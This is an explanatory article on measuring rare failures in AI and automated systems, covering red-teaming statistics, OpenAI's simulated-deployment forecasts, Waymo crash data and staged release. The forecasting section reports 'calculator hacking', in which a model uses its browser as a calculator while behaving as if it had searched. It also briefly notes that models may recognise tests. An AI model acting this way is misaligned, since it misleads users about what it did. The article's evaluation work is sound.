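| Errors | Share of total cost, exponential | Pareto, r = 5 | Pareto, r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 10 | 33% | 50% | 80% |
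| Worst 1 in 100 | 6% | 25% | 64% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 13% | 51% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0015% | 1.6% | 26% |

A sample of 1,000 errors has a 37% chance of containing none of the worst thousandth. Missing them hardly matters with an exponential tail, but in the last column a sample without them would, on average, show only about half the true average cost. If r were 10 or more, there would be no finite average, and the estimate would tend to keep growing as the company collected more errors.

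This is harder with a more accurate system, because it produces fewer errors to learn from. The company needs about 3,000 errors to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the million-dollar errors. Even if reviewers caught every error, they would have to check 60,000 invoices from the older program, which has a 5% error rate, or 300,000 from the newer one to find that many.

Importance sampling can help if the company knows what makes an error expensive. An error on a large invoice can usually cost more than one on a small invoice, so the company could test mostly large invoices and then weight the results by how common each size of invoice really is. It would then need far fewer tests to estimate the average cost, unless some of the expensive errors occurred on small invoices. For example, the program might misplace a decimal point and pay a supplier $1 million instead of $1,000.

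## Red teaming, pre-release tests and evidence from deployment

A company that tests mostly large invoices may never learn that its program misplaces decimal points on small ones. Developers use red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, to find failures nobody has anticipated. A red team might give the invoice program crumpled scans or invoices that show two totals. Such searches often find problems that ordinary tests miss, but developers learn little from them about how often those problems will occur.

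### Why a search gives no failure rate

A random sample of real inputs gives an estimate of how often a system fails in use, but a red team picks inputs because they look troublesome. If the system fails on 40 of the 200 invoices that a red team tries, the team has shown that the system has a problem, but not that it gets 20% of all invoices wrong. Invoices like those 40 may arrive every day or never.

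After the red team finds a problem, the company can measure how often it occurs in ordinary invoices. Suppose the red team notices that the program often fails when an invoice shows two totals. The company checks a random sample of last year's invoices and finds two totals on 3% of them. It then tests the program on 500 randomly chosen invoices with two totals, and the program gets 50 (10%) wrong. The problem therefore affects about 0.3% of all invoices (3% × 10%).

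According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red-teaming exercise that finds nothing does not imply that the risks are low, and the results can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the kind of risk named in the instructions affected the results about as much as the choice of model. A team that reports few problems in some area may not have been told to look there. The paper also concludes that readers need to see the instructions to interpret a published success rate for attacks.

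### Effort, overlap and the rate of new finds

If a red team finds no failures in 300 hours, that result has no error bound without a model of the search. The simplest model assumes that the team is equally likely to find a failure in every hour. By the rule of three, 300 hours without finding one would then show, with 95% confidence, that the team finds fewer than one failure per 100 hours on average.

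That figure measures how hard it is for this team to find failures. As with fuzzing, it helps judge the danger from attackers with similar skills and resources. It doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter failures, since a problem that testers struggle to imagine may come up constantly in a trade they know nothing about.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Teams tend to try their best ideas first, so the last 100 hours may add much less than the first 100. A developer can measure how well a team detects faults by planting known ones in a copy of the system. If the team finds nine out of ten planted faults but nothing else, the system probably has few other faults of the same kind. As with planted targets in visual search, this method works only for faults that resemble the planted ones.

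Two teams that work separately provide more information than one. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning gives

total failures ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

If team B found half of the failures that team A found, it probably found about half of all the failures. Suppose A found 20 failures and B found 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is then 30, and since the teams have found 25 different failures, about five remain. If they had only two in common, the estimated total would be 150, with 117 still to find.

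The formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, which is false when a system has a few obvious problems and many obscure ones. Suppose a system has 20 easy failures and 100 hard ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any given easy failure and a 2% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each team finds 18 easy failures and 2 hard ones, and about 16 of their finds are the same. The formula then gives a total of about 25. The teams have found 24 between them, so they would conclude that one is left when there are really 96. Similar training or instructions make the underestimate worse, because the teams overlook the same things. If a manager tells the teams to look in different places, they will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

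The rate of new finds can also suggest when to stop testing. A team that finds 16 new failures in its first week, 8 in its second, 4 in its third and 2 in its fourth could expect only about two more if the halving continued indefinitely. Good–Turing estimation makes a similar inference from the number of failures seen only once. But finds may also decline because the team has run out of ideas. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* points out that rewriting the instructions takes almost no effort compared with a larger search, so a developer can change them and see whether the finds resume. If they do, the decline had more to do with the limits of the old search than with how few failures were left in the system.

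### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has tried to predict failure rates from ordinary conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified user conversations with earlier ChatGPT models, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language-model grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader labelled a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compared the results with their forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

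The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalized these forecasts before looking at the model's real failure rates, although they had improved their method after the model's release.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Forecast | Observed | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 times |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 times |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times |
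| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between their test setup and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

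OpenAI's older tests used deliberately difficult prompts on which previous models had misbehaved. These tests were much worse than the simulated conversations at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among the 13 cases of prohibited content in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 and the older tests in 7. For extremism, the older tests recorded a failure rate of 0.0% for all four models, so they missed the changes in real use. The real rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

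A simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was about as accurate overall for GPT-5.4 as the simulation. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better mainly among the kinds whose frequency changed substantially (8 of 11), which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

Even very large samples can miss failures that happen many times in wider use. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, found no new kind of misbehaviour, and concluded that any kind they had missed occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies. This limit is about seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because they assumed they would reliably detect a new problem only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new problems at once. A problem just below their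 limit could still occur almost 29,000 times in a billion replies.

Zero counts also need careful interpretation. The researchers add half a failure to each count, so a simulation with no failures in 100,000 replies gives a forecast of 0.5 per 100,000. That is a reasonable best guess, but the 95% upper bound is six times higher, at 3 per 100,000. The error bars in their charts extend one standard error each way, about half as far as a 95% interval would.

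The same grader labelled the replies before and after release, so the comparison also can't reveal errors that the grader always misses. If it missed half of the misbehaviour both times, the forecasts would look just as accurate. The results exclude business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files. The assumption that tests resemble real use is also weaker for models that can recognise a test.

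Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of the method without OpenAI's data. With 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the forecasts for three models were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Neither version helps much with failures too rare to appear in the sample.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful test of these ideas because crashes are hard to overlook and people have driven far enough to provide a good comparison. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They started from the 2013 rates for American drivers, 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

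| Aim (95% confidence) | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Detect that the rate is 20% lower than the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars were safe by test driving them before release. They recommended other testing methods, pilot projects, and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

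Waymo is the largest source of such evidence, and it drove most of its miles carrying passengers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers, and about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58.

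The uncertainty is larger for the rarer event. If the human rates are exact, those counts give a 95% interval of about 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes, and about 85% to 99% for serious ones. Both reductions are clear, partly because a reduction of 80% or more is much easier to detect than the 20% in RAND's example. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported a similar result from about 50 million of Waymo's miles. The cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall, though their overall crash rate was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

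Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record without any deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a perfect record would barely have shown that the cars were safer. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths, which it includes in its serious injury category.

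These results count against the strongest version of the claim, that total harm rises as a system improves. Injury crashes per mile fell by a factor of 5.6, so they would increase in total only if passengers travelled more than 5.6 miles by Waymo for every mile of human driving replaced. By this arithmetic, Waymo's own estimate that total driving would have to rise by over 80% is much too low. But the record compares Waymo with human drivers rather than with an older, less accurate automated system, and crashes are not plausible errors.

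The record also covers only surface streets. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, and a year later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on November 5. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. Nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so these incidents would not have added to the crash count even if the record had covered freeways.

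Waymo already knew that construction zones were a problem. After similar incidents in May led to an earlier pause, it made changes and gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. Anyone watching could also have seen that the cars were in the wrong place. The case is therefore poor evidence that rare, convincing errors escape review. It is better evidence that a long record in one setting may not carry over to another, and that a repair needs its own tests. Three cars entering the same closure also suggests a shared weakness, so counting each car's miles as independent evidence could make the record look stronger than it is.

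Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, notes that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles belong to versions it no longer uses. Waymo replies that separating the versions would leave too few miles for each, and that grouping them is common in vehicle safety research. The combined figure fairly measures the service's record so far, but it is weaker evidence about the latest version.

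### A release decision

Imagine a company that has tested a new AI assistant on 100,000 typical requests without finding a failure. It expects people to use the assistant a billion times in the first year. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per 100,000 uses, so

1,000,000,000 × 3 / 100,000 = 30,000 failures

If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 60,000.

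Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. If people would otherwise keep using an assistant that fails once in 10,000 uses, it would fail 100,000 times in the same billion uses. The new assistant would be an improvement even at the upper bound, as long as each of its failures did no more damage. If one failure could kill someone, 60,000 possible failures would be far too many.

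With the same grader, the company would need 10 million clean test results to lower the bound from 60,000 to 600. A perfect grader would only halve the bound, unless the current one always misses one kind of failure.

A staged release uses real requests as further tests. The company first allows a million uses, then 10 million, then 100 million, and moves to the next stage only if its monitoring has found no failures. The table assumes that the monitor, like the grader, detects half of the failures.

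| Stage | Uses | Possible failures, given the previous bound | Bound on the failure rate if nobody notices a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 100,000 | None reach users | 6 in 100,000 |
| First stage | 1 million | 60 | 6 in 1 million |
| Second stage | 10 million | 60 | 6 in 10 million |
| Third stage | 100 million | 60 | 6 in 100 million |
| Everyone | 889 million | 53 | |

If no failures appear at any stage, the upper bound for the whole year falls from 60,000 failures to about 230. This is because the extra evidence narrows the range of plausible failure rates, not because the assistant has improved. The stages would also probably have exposed a bad assistant before most people could use it.

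For example, suppose the assistant's true failure rate is one in a million uses. It would probably pass the tests before release, and an immediate full release would lead to about 1,000 failures. In the staged release, there is a 61% chance that the monitor would detect no failures in the first million uses. In the next 10 million, it would detect about five on average, and the chance of detecting none is less than 1%. The company would therefore almost certainly find the problem within the first 11 million uses, which would produce about 11 failures on average instead of 1,000. It could then decide whether to repair the assistant or accept the failure rate.

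This evidence depends on how many failures the monitor notices. If it noticed only a tenth of them, a first stage with no detected failures would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate, which is no better than the original tests with a perfect grader. Plausible failures are harder to notice, so a clean stage is weaker evidence against them. Early users may also differ from later ones, and some requests, such as those about annual tax returns, may not arrive until months after the release. If a single failure would be catastrophic, even the first stage is too dangerous without some other protection.

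*FIRE* (2026) describes such protection for experiments connected to a company's live services. Engineers isolated the experiments, limited the machines they could affect and used monitors to stop them when something went wrong. Faults continued during the 81 days after all three safeguards were in place, but the company recorded no resulting burden on its resources. The paper presents this as evidence of containment and doesn't claim that the safeguards made faults rarer. In the formula for harm, they reduced the harm from each failure, c, but other methods are needed to reduce the failure rate, p.

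### Costs and assumptions of the alternatives

More testing and staged release are only two of the options. Each has a different cost, and each depends on an assumption that the others may not need:

| Option | Main cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| More sampling | Running and grading more tests | Tests resemble real use, and the grader's miss rate is known |
| Targeted search | Skilled people's time | The searchers think of the important failures |
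| Abstention | People handle the cases that the system declines | The system can tell when it is likely to be wrong |
| Restricted use | Lost benefits from the excluded uses | Someone can name the dangerous uses in advance |
| Staged release | Delay, monitoring and some harm to early users | The monitor notices failures, and early use resembles later use |
| Safety case | Expert analysis and independent review | The argument omits no important hazard |

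Abstention means the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) tested an abstention rule on a large company's purchasing records. Their simple simulated agent took the step staff had most often taken in the same situation. It handed the decision to a person instead if the records contained fewer than 50 examples of the situation, a lot of money was at stake, or staff had responded in too many different ways.

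They also worked out what such a rule costs. If an automated step costs a, a human one costs h and a wrong automated step does damage c, then

expected cost per case = a × steps + (h − a) × steps handed over + c × wrong automated steps

Handing over more decisions raises the second term and lowers the third. Pal and Bhattacharya tried several limits on how varied the past responses could be, using 50,347 later cases that the agent had not learned from:

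| Limit on variety | Decisions handed over per case | Cases with no wrong automated step |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| Medium | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| Lenient | 1.90 | 45.2% |

The strict limit requires 1.12 more human decisions per case than the lenient one and prevents a wrong step in about 10 more cases per 100. It is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding one flawed case matters more than the roughly 11 extra human decisions needed to do so. The low success rates are weak evidence about modern agents, because this agent was very basic and every departure from what staff had done counted as wrong.

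Small risks also add up over a series of steps. With the medium limit, the agent never asked for help in 42% of cases, but it completed only 16% of all cases without either asking for help or taking a wrong step. The rule detects unusual or ambiguous situations, so it would not stop a program that confidently enters the subtotal of an ordinary invoice, which is why abstention is weakest against plausible errors.

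Restricting use can work even when nobody can predict the errors, if the restriction limits the damage an error can do rather than the inputs the system handles. A company could let its invoice program pay up to $5,000 automatically and require a person to approve anything larger. A misplaced decimal point on any invoice then could not send a supplier $1 million without approval. Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways restricts the inputs, which removes a known source of danger but also the benefit of faster trips.

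A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo describes its own as an explanation of the system, the methods and measures used to check it, and the results. The company says it assesses each new version against set criteria before release and later uses its crash record to check that process. Assessment before release can cover hazards for which there are too few miles to estimate a rate. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

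Such an argument is only as strong as the weakest step it depends on. For the AI assistant, a safety case might combine the 100,000 tests, a limit on what the assistant can do without approval and the results of the first million uses. A reviewer would then want to know how the company established that the monitor notices half of all failures. If the company had measured this with planted errors that were easier to spot than real ones, the bound of 6 in a million after the first stage would be too low, however careful the rest of the analysis was.
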